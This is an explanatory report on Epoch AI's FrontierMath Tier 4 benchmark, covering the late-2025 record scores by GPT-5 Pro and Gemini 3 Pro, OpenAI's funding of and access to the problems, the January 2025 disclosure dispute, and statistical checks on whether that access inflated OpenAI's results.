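# The late-2025 record scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and OpenAI's funding of the benchmark

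## FrontierMath Tier 4 and the two record scores

FrontierMath is a benchmark that researchers use to compare AI models. It has several hundred original mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians, and all but a few are kept private. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that measures what AI systems can do, built and runs the test. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paid for it. The hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems. Epoch reported record Tier 4 scores of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

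Both scores are low by current standards. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026), a history of AI in mathematics by one of the benchmark's contributors, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90% on Tier 4 by the summer of 2026. The two older records are still worth examining because OpenAI had funded the benchmark and held much of the answer key when its own model was tested.

Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its purpose is to help the AI community and the public measure AI capabilities accurately. Most of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, according to the press coverage excerpted in Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. But the technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems.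 Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's involvement until 20 December.

### What the problems test

Every FrontierMath problem has a short, definite answer, typically an integer or an exact symbolic expression, so a computer can mark it without anyone reading a proof. This makes it practical to mark hundreds of problems, but it also means a model can get credit for reaching the right answer by a route the problem's author never intended. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, noted that solutions to two of his Tier 4 problems were valid but relied on numerical shortcuts he had not planned for.

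The benchmark originally had 350 problems, with 300 in a base set that Epoch calls Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. The base set ranges from undergraduate mathematics to early research. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. Epoch has said that Tier 4 problems can take weeks.

To separate different kinds of difficulty, Epoch AI asked the people who wrote the Tiers 1–3 problems to rate each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it demanded. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch compared these ratings with the results of one strong model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model did worse on problems that needed more background (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24), while the correlation for creativity was only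 −0.09. None of these correlations is large, but they suggest that the test measures knowledge and exact computation more reliably than invention. Epoch's explanation is that a solver that knows more of the literature has to invent less. One contributor was sure that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in print, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

### How mathematicians wrote Tier 4

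The best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath at its launch. By April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini was solving around 20%, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Elliot Glazer, the mathematician Epoch had hired for the project, then moved on to a fourth tier of harder problems, which OpenAI also commissioned.

Yang-Hui He was one of thirty mathematicians whom Epoch flew to Berkeley in May 2025 to finish the set. As he recalls the brief, each was to invent a problem that a professional would work on personally, or would hand to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. However abstract the question, the answer had to be a single exact number of at least some 20 digits. Nobody guesses a 20-digit number, so a correct one is fair evidence that the solver did something right. (Epoch's own description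 of the format is looser: answers are often integers, but not always.)

The meeting took place on 17 and 18 May, according to Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* page. Epoch AI told applicants that participants were to bring a problem built around a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in neighbouring fields on versions that would be harder for AI to solve. A panel of five judges, one each for topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry, assessed the resulting problems along with others from earlier in the project.

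The mathematicians tested their problems on o4-mini. Scientific American reported that a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem the model failed to solve, and that everyone signed a non-disclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the judges, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level question, and it produced the answer in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

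Epoch paid for problems that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve in the spring of 2025, so the initial scores were near zero partly because of how the problems were chosen. A later model that solved a few of them had surpassed o4-mini, but this is weaker evidence of how close it was to a working mathematician's ability.

Epoch has published two of the 50 problems, and He reprints one of them, by Ono. The solver must first find the smallest prime number, ℓ₁, that meets several conditions from algebraic number theory. One condition is that the "class number" of a number system built from the square root of −ℓ₁ must be a second prime, ℓ₂. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in that system. Another condition is that the curve Y² = X³ − ℓ₁²X must have exactly four rational points, including the one at infinity. Known theorems and a short search are enough to find both primes,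 which are ℓ₁ = 227 and ℓ₂ = 5.

Then the problem turns to analysis. It defines two functions of a complex variable, F as an infinite sum and G as an infinite product, and asks for the limit α of

F − G + F/G − G/F

as the variable drops towards the point ℓ₁/(4ℓ₂) on the real line. Both functions blow up there. But F is one of Ramanujan's "mock theta functions", and a specialist will know that near such a point F − G settles down to a finite value, while the two ratios both tend to 1 and cancel. What remains is to find the minimal polynomial of α (the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has α as a root), evaluate it at both primes, add the results, raise the sum to the power ℓ₂ − 1 and divide by the degree of a related number field. The answer is an integer of some seventy digits. Someone outside number theory would struggle even to read the question, yet for the right specialist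 much of the work lies in recognising what F is.

### One evaluation, step by step

Epoch tests most models inside a scaffold, software that gives the model one problem and a prompt with the rules, supplies tools and collects the answer. The model can reason in text and write Python code, which the scaffold runs for up to 30 seconds at a time. The code can use standard libraries for algebra and number theory. The Python tool saves nothing between runs, so the model must redefine whatever it needs each time, and it sees only what its code prints.

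To submit an answer, the model calls a second tool with the code for a function named answer(), which takes no inputs and returns the answer in the form the problem specifies. The scaffold runs the function, again for at most 30 seconds. A correct result earns 1 point, while a wrong result or no submission earns 0, with no partial credit.

Epoch AI also limits the length of each conversation, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model must submit an answer in its next message once the conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at 1,000,000. Epoch raised the token limit tenfold on 13 November 2025, between the two records, because models kept reaching the old limit.

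Only 48 of the 50 Tier 4 problems count toward the score. The other two are public samples, which a developer could have trained a model on. Each scored problem is worth about two percentage points, and a single extra correct answer can set a record.

### Who holds the problems

OpenAI owns the 300 base problems. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, but it may test any company's model on them and publish the results. Access is separate from ownership and differs between the two sets. The table leaves out the twelve public samples and follows the list in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

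| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | What Epoch withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 statements and their solutions |

The shared problems are the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has, and the held-out problems are the 20 that Epoch keeps back. "Held-out" is stricter in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has all 290 questions and lacks only some of the solutions. OpenAI has never had the held-out Tier 4 problems in any form. Epoch sometimes also counts the two public Tier 4 samples among the problems OpenAI has, which gives 30 of 50. According to Epoch AI, most other developers have only the twelve public samples across all tiers.

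### October 2025: GPT-5 Pro

The first record came from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, which compared GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, from Elon Musk's company xAI. All three are settings that use a lot of computation on each question. Epoch tested them just before GPT-5 Pro got an API, the interface through which other software can call a model. Epoch's data on model releases dates GPT-5 Pro to 7 October 2025, which places the comparison in that month.

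Epoch couldn't use the standard scaffold without an API, so its staff entered the problems in the companies' web apps with a simple prompt and graded the results by hand. The apps could run code and search the web. Epoch allowed searching because the problems were not public and because it considered looking up papers a legitimate way to do mathematics.

Epoch's longer report on Deep Think describes the manual testing. Google commissioned the report, and Epoch kept editorial control. Four people typed in all 350 FrontierMath problems over several days. They took a screenshot each time to show that the right mode was on, and a colleague checked the screenshots. If the app gave no response, they tried again, up to ten times. Epoch marked answers correct if they were clearly right but not in the requested format, which added one problem to Deep Think's Tier 4 score.

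GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems (13%), Deep Think solved 5 (10%), and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer. Epoch said that a lead of one problem was not statistically significant, so the October result is better read as a tie for first than as a win for OpenAI. Deep Think solved a problem by Jonathan Novak on limits in random matrix theory that no other developer's model had solved. Novak called the model's approach "identical to what I had in mind".

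Once the API opened, Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro again, this time on the standard scaffold, whose prompt offers Python but no web search. The model again solved six problems, but not the same six. Across the two runs it solved eight different problems, four of them both times. Epoch reports this as a pass@2 of 17%, which is the share of problems solved at least once in two attempts. One of the four problems solved in both runs had never been solved by any other model, and it brought the number of Tier 4 problems solved by any model to nine.

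Epoch mentioned the funding in the same post as the scores: "OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28/48 problems and solutions." It added that it held out the other 20, which included five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved.

### November 2025: Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* entry, and Epoch tested it through the API soon afterwards. It solved 9 of the 48 problems (19%), even though Epoch marked some failed API calls as wrong answers. As of six weeks earlier, all the models Epoch had ever tested had together solved nine problems.

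The comparison with GPT-5 Pro is a little uneven. GPT-5 Pro's October run through the API had a tenth of the token budget available to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five days after Epoch raised the limit. Epoch did rerun some recent strong models under the new limit, and the gap of three problems is small. Google had no access to any private problems.

Epoch AI's page listing the 19% score has a less specific notice than the October post. In it, Epoch AI acknowledges "funding from OpenAI, who has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark" and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers can tell from the notice that OpenAI had some advantage, but they have to follow the link to learn how large it was.

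Both records were set on v1, the original version of the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, by Epoch AI, reports that a corrected v2 replaced it on 12 June 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%. Epoch AI ran that test by hand on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5.4 Pro later raised the record to 38%, and OpenAI gave Epoch AI access to the model before its release for that test.

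## The January 2025 dispute over disclosure and access

Epoch named OpenAI as the funder alongside its October 2025 scores, but had not mentioned the company when it launched FrontierMath a year earlier. In January 2025, people argued publicly about what Epoch had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems and what OpenAI could do with their work.

### From the first paper to the clarification

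Epoch started collecting problems around September 2024, when, according to Scientific American, it hired Elliot Glazer for the project. It published the FrontierMath paper on 7 November. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch says it asked for permission before the November launch but got it only ahead of the 20 December announcement of o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. The first four versions of the paper therefore did not mention OpenAI.

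OpenAI highlighted FrontierMath in its o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI gave the model's score as 25.2%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. On the day of the announcement, Epoch posted a fifth version of the paper with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

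"Support" could mean many things, and the footnote did not indicate that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions. Epoch did not confirm the access until a month after the o3 announcement. Later accounts sometimes merge the disclosures of funding and access. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, dates both to the day of the announcement.

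It did so because of a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) describes the poster, meemi, as an Epoch contractor. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or type them into online editors such as Overleaf. Meemi believed most contributors took this to mean that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch had not actively told them about OpenAI's funding, even after 20 December. The post also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and solutions and was using them for "validation", which usually means checking models during development.

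Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied on 19 January. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions" and said that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Around 23 January, Epoch followed up with a longer clarification that set out for the first time who owned the problems.

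### The critics' case

The best-supported complaint concerns the contributors. They believed they were writing problems for an independent nonprofit's private test, but OpenAI, whose models the test would measure, had most of the answers. Carina Hong, a mathematician, reported that six contributors had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the problems, and nobody published a survey of the others, but Epoch conceded the general point that many contributors had not known.

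For some of them, disclosure was more than a courtesy, because people worried about the dangers of AI might gladly help measure what it can do but refuse to help a developer improve it. One contributor, commenting on the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, had guessed from the start that the project had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. This mathematician drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and in hindsight was glad to have stayed. Other contributors never got to make that choice. Disclosure also mattered for pay, since, as meemi pointed out, many people will work for less for a charity-funded nonprofit than for OpenAI.

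OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal, and readers on LessWrong immediately told Besiroglu to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how the industry tests AI, argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, citing the unwritten promise and the secrecy.

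Even if OpenAI kept its promise fully, it could gain from the test set without training on it. Much of AI research consists of trying many changes and keeping the ones that work. A company that has the problems and answers can test every experimental model on them, see which changes raise the score, and use those changes in its next model. A company without the answers sees only its finished model's score, which measures its progress but is much less useful for deciding what to try next.

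Using a good benchmark to choose between versions of a model helps researchers find real improvements, but it also inflates the score. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 10% of all problems of this kind. On a particular set of 300 problems, each version will solve about 30, give or take five, depending on which problems happen to suit it. If those differences are independent, the best of the ten will typically solve about 38. That version scores nearly 13% on this set but would still score 10% on fresh problems. The real inflation would probably be smaller, because versions of one model tend to succeed on the same problems. Still, this is a kind of overfitting that a promise not to train on the problems does not prevent.

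*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* says that the worked solutions could also be used to test process reward models, which some reasoning systems use to grade each step of an argument and steer another model towards promising steps. It is hard to tell how well these graders handle difficult mathematics, and problems with expert solutions would be excellent for testing them. The post says that the verbal promise allowed this use, but does not claim that OpenAI did it.

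One commenter on the post argued that OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems as a test, or hired mathematicians to write new ones, and would have lost only a little time. The post's author agreed that the delay would have been short, provided that the mathematicians were equally willing to work for OpenAI directly. That seems right, and it suggests that access to FrontierMath gave OpenAI's research only a modest advantage. It does much less to resolve doubts about OpenAI's score. A private test set would have helped its research just as much without casting doubt on its FrontierMath results.

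Epoch's clarification had announced a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Paul Romer, an economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize, called this safeguard a sham in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay mathematicians, perhaps even the same ones, to solve them too. Its competitors cannot do this because only OpenAI receives the statements. He compared OpenAI to a rich kid who gets every possible exam question in advance and hires help to prepare the answers.

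Romer also rejected Glazer's claim on Reddit that OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about its results. Glazer's assumption makes sense in science, where getting caught lying ends a researcher's career. Romer argued that in a winner-take-all market, a lie only has to last until the firm has an unbeatable lead, because customers will have no alternative by the time the truth comes out. This is a good reason not to accept a company's word as proof, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied, and Romer offered none. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch later ran its own test of the model.

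Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that human-level AI is near, told Fortune that the o3 announcement was "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective and made OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. Meyer reports that Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangement with Epoch and to say whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly" or used it to generate further training data. Those were the right questions. The charge of manipulation is harder to assess, but OpenAI did leave out an important detail. About a quarter of the problems were then at the level of mathematical olympiads, the easiest of the three levels, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many of o3's correct answers came from that group. Glazer said that o3 had solved problems at all three levels but probably still struggled with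 the hardest.

### The case for Epoch and OpenAI

Epoch AI's first defence is that hundreds of original problems from professional mathematicians cost a lot. It says it approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. A client who commissions work normally owns it, but Epoch kept the right to test any company's model and publish the results, which is arguably the most valuable right for the public. Epoch has since used it to report a record score for Google that was higher than OpenAI's.

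OpenAI also had a reason of its own to leave the problems out of training. A company can find out whether its new model can reason or has merely memorised only by testing it on problems it has not seen. Besiroglu made this argument in his reply, and several critics accepted it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, for example, says the set was too valuable for OpenAI to waste on memorisation. The argument is a weaker defence against the worry about repeated testing, because a company that values a clean test will want to use it.

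Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, answered that worry for the company. He wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3" and did not train on anything derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. He said he was extremely confident of this because OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that it would announce. An Effective Altruism Forum user, bruce, preserved the statement in a running summary of the dispute.

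If this is accurate, OpenAI could not have trained o3 on problems it had not yet downloaded or chosen a version of the model by scores it had not yet seen. The timeline is consistent with this account. Epoch had begun creating the problems only around September, meemi noted, which left little time to build a model around them before December. meemi also conceded that spreading the validation rumour was wrong if McAleese was right.

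Still, McAleese worked for OpenAI, which had the most to lose, and nobody outside the company could check his account. It also covered only o1 and o3. OpenAI already had most of the base problems when it was developing GPT-5 Pro, which set a Tier 4 record in October 2025, and meemi expected the company to use them to guide future models. Even if McAleese's account of December 2024 was true, it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the problems in developing GPT-5 Pro.

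### Two discrepancies in Epoch's account

Epoch's statements in January did not fully agree on whether its hold-out set was ready. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had not seen a separate "hold-out set that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". The present tense suggests that the set was ready. But Glazer, who was in charge of the problems, said at about the same time that Epoch was "currently developing" it, in a comment that Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reproduces. A few days later, Epoch confirmed in a clarification that it was still "finalizing" the set.

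When OpenAI announced o3's score, and for weeks afterwards, Epoch had no set of unseen problems to check it on. Glazer said openly that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test, though he believed it was legitimate.

The held-out set also became less secret during the month. Besiroglu had said OpenAI hadn't seen it, and Glazer promised to test o3 on problems to which OpenAI had "zero prior exposure", adding that "This will be airtight." Then the clarification announced that OpenAI would get the problem statements. Romer concluded that Epoch's bosses had overruled Glazer. But Epoch could also have tested o3 before handing over the statements, since the clarification gives no date for the handover. In that case, only the test before the handover would have been airtight. The accounts of the set's funding also conflicted. meemi recalled Besiroglu saying in December that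 it was independently funded, but the clarification said that OpenAI had commissioned it and would own it.

The other discrepancy concerns what Epoch could tell its contributors. Besiroglu blamed the contract, which "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". According to the clarification, however, Epoch could have told contributors all along that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from disclosing that the sponsor was an AI company. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading, because he also said that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an unnamed AI lab was funding the work.

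On that reading, the contract explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name before 20 December. It does not explain why many of them were never told that an AI company was involved, which would have been enough for a cautious mathematician to ask questions or decline. Nor does it explain why Epoch, which had permission to name OpenAI from 20 December, said nothing about ownership and access for another month, until meemi's post forced it to. By meemi's account, Epoch still did not write to the contributors. OpenAI insisted on the secrecy at first, but the later silence was Epoch's own failure. It may not have been intentional. meemi thought poor coordination was a plausible explanation, since the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have been the ones who dealt with OpenAI.

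Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that Epoch had disclosed "the OpenAI funding relationship" only to contributors who explicitly asked. If those contributors learned OpenAI's name before December, this conflicts with Besiroglu's statement that Epoch did not name the lab. But Sevilla may have meant the sponsorship in general, or conversations after the restriction ended.

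### What Epoch changed

In its January clarification, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. It also said it was contacting existing contributors individually. In June, Sevilla went further and committed Epoch to owning the benchmarks it developed in future and giving AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing a benchmark outright or by selling access to any company on the same terms. He also said Epoch would clearly name a benchmark's funders whenever it released one. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

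OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4 by the time of the January clarification, and Epoch AI confirmed in June that OpenAI would again be the only AI company with access. The promise of equal access therefore did not apply to the benchmark on which GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro set their records. But Epoch did tighten the safeguard for Tier 4. OpenAI has never seen the held-out problems, so it cannot pay anyone to solve them. Romer's objection therefore still applies to the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, but not to those in Tier 4.

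Epoch AI has clearly improved its disclosure. Its pages for the original and corrected versions of Tier 4 both carry the notice about OpenAI. The first line of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, its newer benchmark of unsolved research problems, credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

Epoch now also publishes a list of its paying clients, *Funders*, which includes other AI developers besides OpenAI. It lists Google DeepMind as paying for a joint report in 2024/25, model evaluations in 2025, and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. OpenAI paid again in 2026, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to the open problems. All three companies in the October 2025 comparison were therefore Epoch's clients within about a year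 of it. If payment alone biased Epoch's tests, it would be hard to say in whose favour, but OpenAI had a distinctive advantage in its access to the problems.

Epoch may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off the list, and it gives no amounts for its commercial clients, so readers cannot compare what OpenAI and Google paid. It does give amounts for most of the large donations it receives. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted Epoch about $48 million since 2022, including $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

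## Whether access raised OpenAI's scores

Epoch withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI so that outsiders could check whether access raised OpenAI's scores without relying on the company's word. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the shared problems than on the withheld ones, by more than any difference in difficulty would explain. In all three Tier 4 comparisons below, they did worse on the shared problems.

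The table uses the figures Epoch AI published when it announced each model's score. The last column gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test on those figures. This is the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the solved problems had fallen into the two groups at random.

| Model and problems | Shared: solved | Held-out: solved | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
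| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) | about 0.2 |

Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro and called neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. In its earlier report on Google's Deep Think, Epoch AI said it saw no significant differences for OpenAI's models, but gave no figures.

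The first row bears directly on the October 2025 record. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run, and at most three of those can have been shared with OpenAI. In each run it therefore solved at least three of the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received. That is at least 15%, compared with its overall score of 13%. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected a grading error and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem. Epoch AI did not say whether that problem was shared or held out, but the minimum of three holds either way.

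But GPT-5 Pro beat Deep Think by only one problem. If access helped it solve one problem, the two models would have tied without that access, and no statistical test on 48 problems could detect an effect that small.

### Working through the test for GPT-5.2 Pro

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, and ten of those 15 were among the 20 held-out problems. A random selection of 20 problems would include 6.25 of the solved ones on average (15 × 20/48).

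To find the probability of exactly ten, count the ways to pick ten solved problems from the 20 held-out ones and the other five from the 28 shared ones, then divide by the number of ways to pick any 15 problems from 48:

C(20,10) × C(28,5) / C(48,15) = 184,756 × 98,280 / 1,093,260,079,344 ≈ 0.017

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The same formula for eleven to fifteen marked cards adds about 0.004, so the probability of ten or more is about 0.020. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely as the real one. Zero, one or two marked cards in the held-out pile have a combined probability of about 0.007, which brings the total to 0.027.

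If contamination had raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score, we would expect the model to have solved a smaller share of the held-out problems than of the shared ones, but it solved a larger share. A one-sided test for better performance on the shared problems gives a p-value above 0.99.

A difference in the unexpected direction with a p-value of 0.03 still needs explaining, since having the answers should not make a model worse. It could be chance, but it is more likely that the held-out problems are easier. The other two Tier 4 rows differ in the same direction, but they are not fully independent evidence, because all three models faced the same 48 problems and tended to solve the same ones. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, the models Epoch had tested had solved 13 problems between them, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those.

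### The result that leans the other way

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Contamination would produce a gap like this, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one. If the whole gap came from access, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored 42% on Tiers 1–3 without it, instead of 50%.

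This comparison is also a weaker test than the one on Tier 4. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison can only reveal a benefit from having Epoch's solutions. If OpenAI had worked out its own answers to the 53 problems whose Epoch solutions it lacks, as Paul Romer suggested it could, its models might do equally well on both groups.

The two groups may differ in difficulty here too. Epoch AI was still finalising the held-out set in January 2025, months after it began collecting problems, and later problems may have been harder.

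### The missing baseline

If the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier than the shared ones, the comparison is biased in OpenAI's favour. For example, if a model without access would solve half of the held-out problems but only a tenth of the shared ones, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the shared problems would look like a sign that access helped, even though it scored 50% on the held-out ones.

One could compare OpenAI's models with a model from a company that has no access. If that model shows the same gap, difficulty explains it. Gemini 3 Pro would be a good choice, but Epoch has published only its total of nine problems solved, and has given no split for it or for Deep Think. Publishing these splits would reveal nothing about the problems and would do more to settle the question than another OpenAI result.

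A later test of a Google system provides part of the missing baseline. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating agent divides a mathematical project among other agents, all running on Gemini models. Some search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and others review the results. Epoch's staff tested the system on Tier 4, entering the problems and collecting the answers themselves. The developers could not see the problems or watch the system work.

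The AI co-mathematician set a new record by solving 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. The system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, so it probably used far more computation than earlier entrants. It solved three problems that no system had solved before and missed only two that another system had already solved.

GPT-5.4 Pro had earlier solved 18 problems, including seven that had been shared with OpenAI. Since Google's system missed only two previously solved problems, it must have solved at least 16 of those 18, including at least five of the seven shared ones. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore solved at most two shared problems that Google's system did not, even though Google had no access to the problems or their answers.

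This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI's models were reciting solutions to problems otherwise out of reach, but weaker evidence that access didn't help in smaller ways. Google's system came later and had much more time, so its results show that the problems could be solved without access, but not that GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved them without it.

Going by the same totals, the held-out problems are probably easier than the shared ones. Google's system solved between five and seven problems outside the 18 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, and nobody has published which group they belong to. If it solved seven, all of them shared, and missed two held-out problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, then it solved 14 of the 28 shared problems (50%) and nine of the 20 held-out ones (45%). In every other possible case, it did better on the held-out problems, as OpenAI's models did.

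The published totals don't show how much easier the held-out problems were than the shared ones. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, and the totals allow the gap for Google's system to be either larger or smaller than that. A larger gap would mean that OpenAI's model did better on the shared problems than their difficulty would predict. A smaller gap would leave no advantage on the shared problems for access to explain.

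### High scores without access

A high score by an OpenAI model is not suspicious in itself. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro's record in November 2025 without access to any private problem, and Google's AI co-mathematician more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of the corrected benchmark.

Google reached 19% without the answers, but that does not show what GPT-5 Pro would have scored without OpenAI's access. The overlap between the problems that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved is more informative, because it concerns the particular problems on which OpenAI could have had help.

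### Gains too small or too general to detect

With so few problems, the comparison can only detect large effects. A model that solved six of the 20 held-out problems would have to solve 17 of the 28 shared ones, twice the rate, for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard.

The overfitting that critics worried about in January 2025 could be much smaller. For example, a model might score 13% when it would solve only 10% of fresh problems. Epoch would need about 1,800 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

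Comparing scores on the shared and held-out problems would not reveal another kind of benefit, even with thousands of problems. Commenters under meemi's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, feared that OpenAI would use the problems to guide its research. If that made its models better at mathematics in general, their scores would rise on both sets.

Whether this counts as inflating the score depends on what the score is for. It would still accurately measure what the model can do, since the model would be better at mathematics, but it would be a less fair comparison between companies, because OpenAI would have had a research tool that Google lacked. OpenAI's denial that it used FrontierMath this way covers only o1 and o3.

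The comparison also assumes that the held-out problems stay unseen, but Epoch has to send their statements to a company's servers whenever it tests that company's model. When it tested Deep Think, Epoch set the Gemini app not to store the conversations or use them for training. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought OpenAI was unlikely to take questions from its logs, because employees would be uncomfortable with it and might blow the whistle. Nobody there offered evidence that OpenAI had done so. Google could also take questions from its logs, and either company would get them without the answers.

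### Looking for memorised answers

If OpenAI had trained a model directly on the solutions, there should be other signs, and they should be easiest to find in Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 attempted the whole set 32 times. GPT-5 averaged 29% per run and solved 46% of the problems at least once. Epoch then picked ten of the problems GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

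A model that had memorised the 237 solutions would have done far better. GPT-5 also solved only one problem that no other model in Epoch's records had solved. This is limited evidence that access didn't help, because those records include many runs of other OpenAI models, which might have benefited from the same access.

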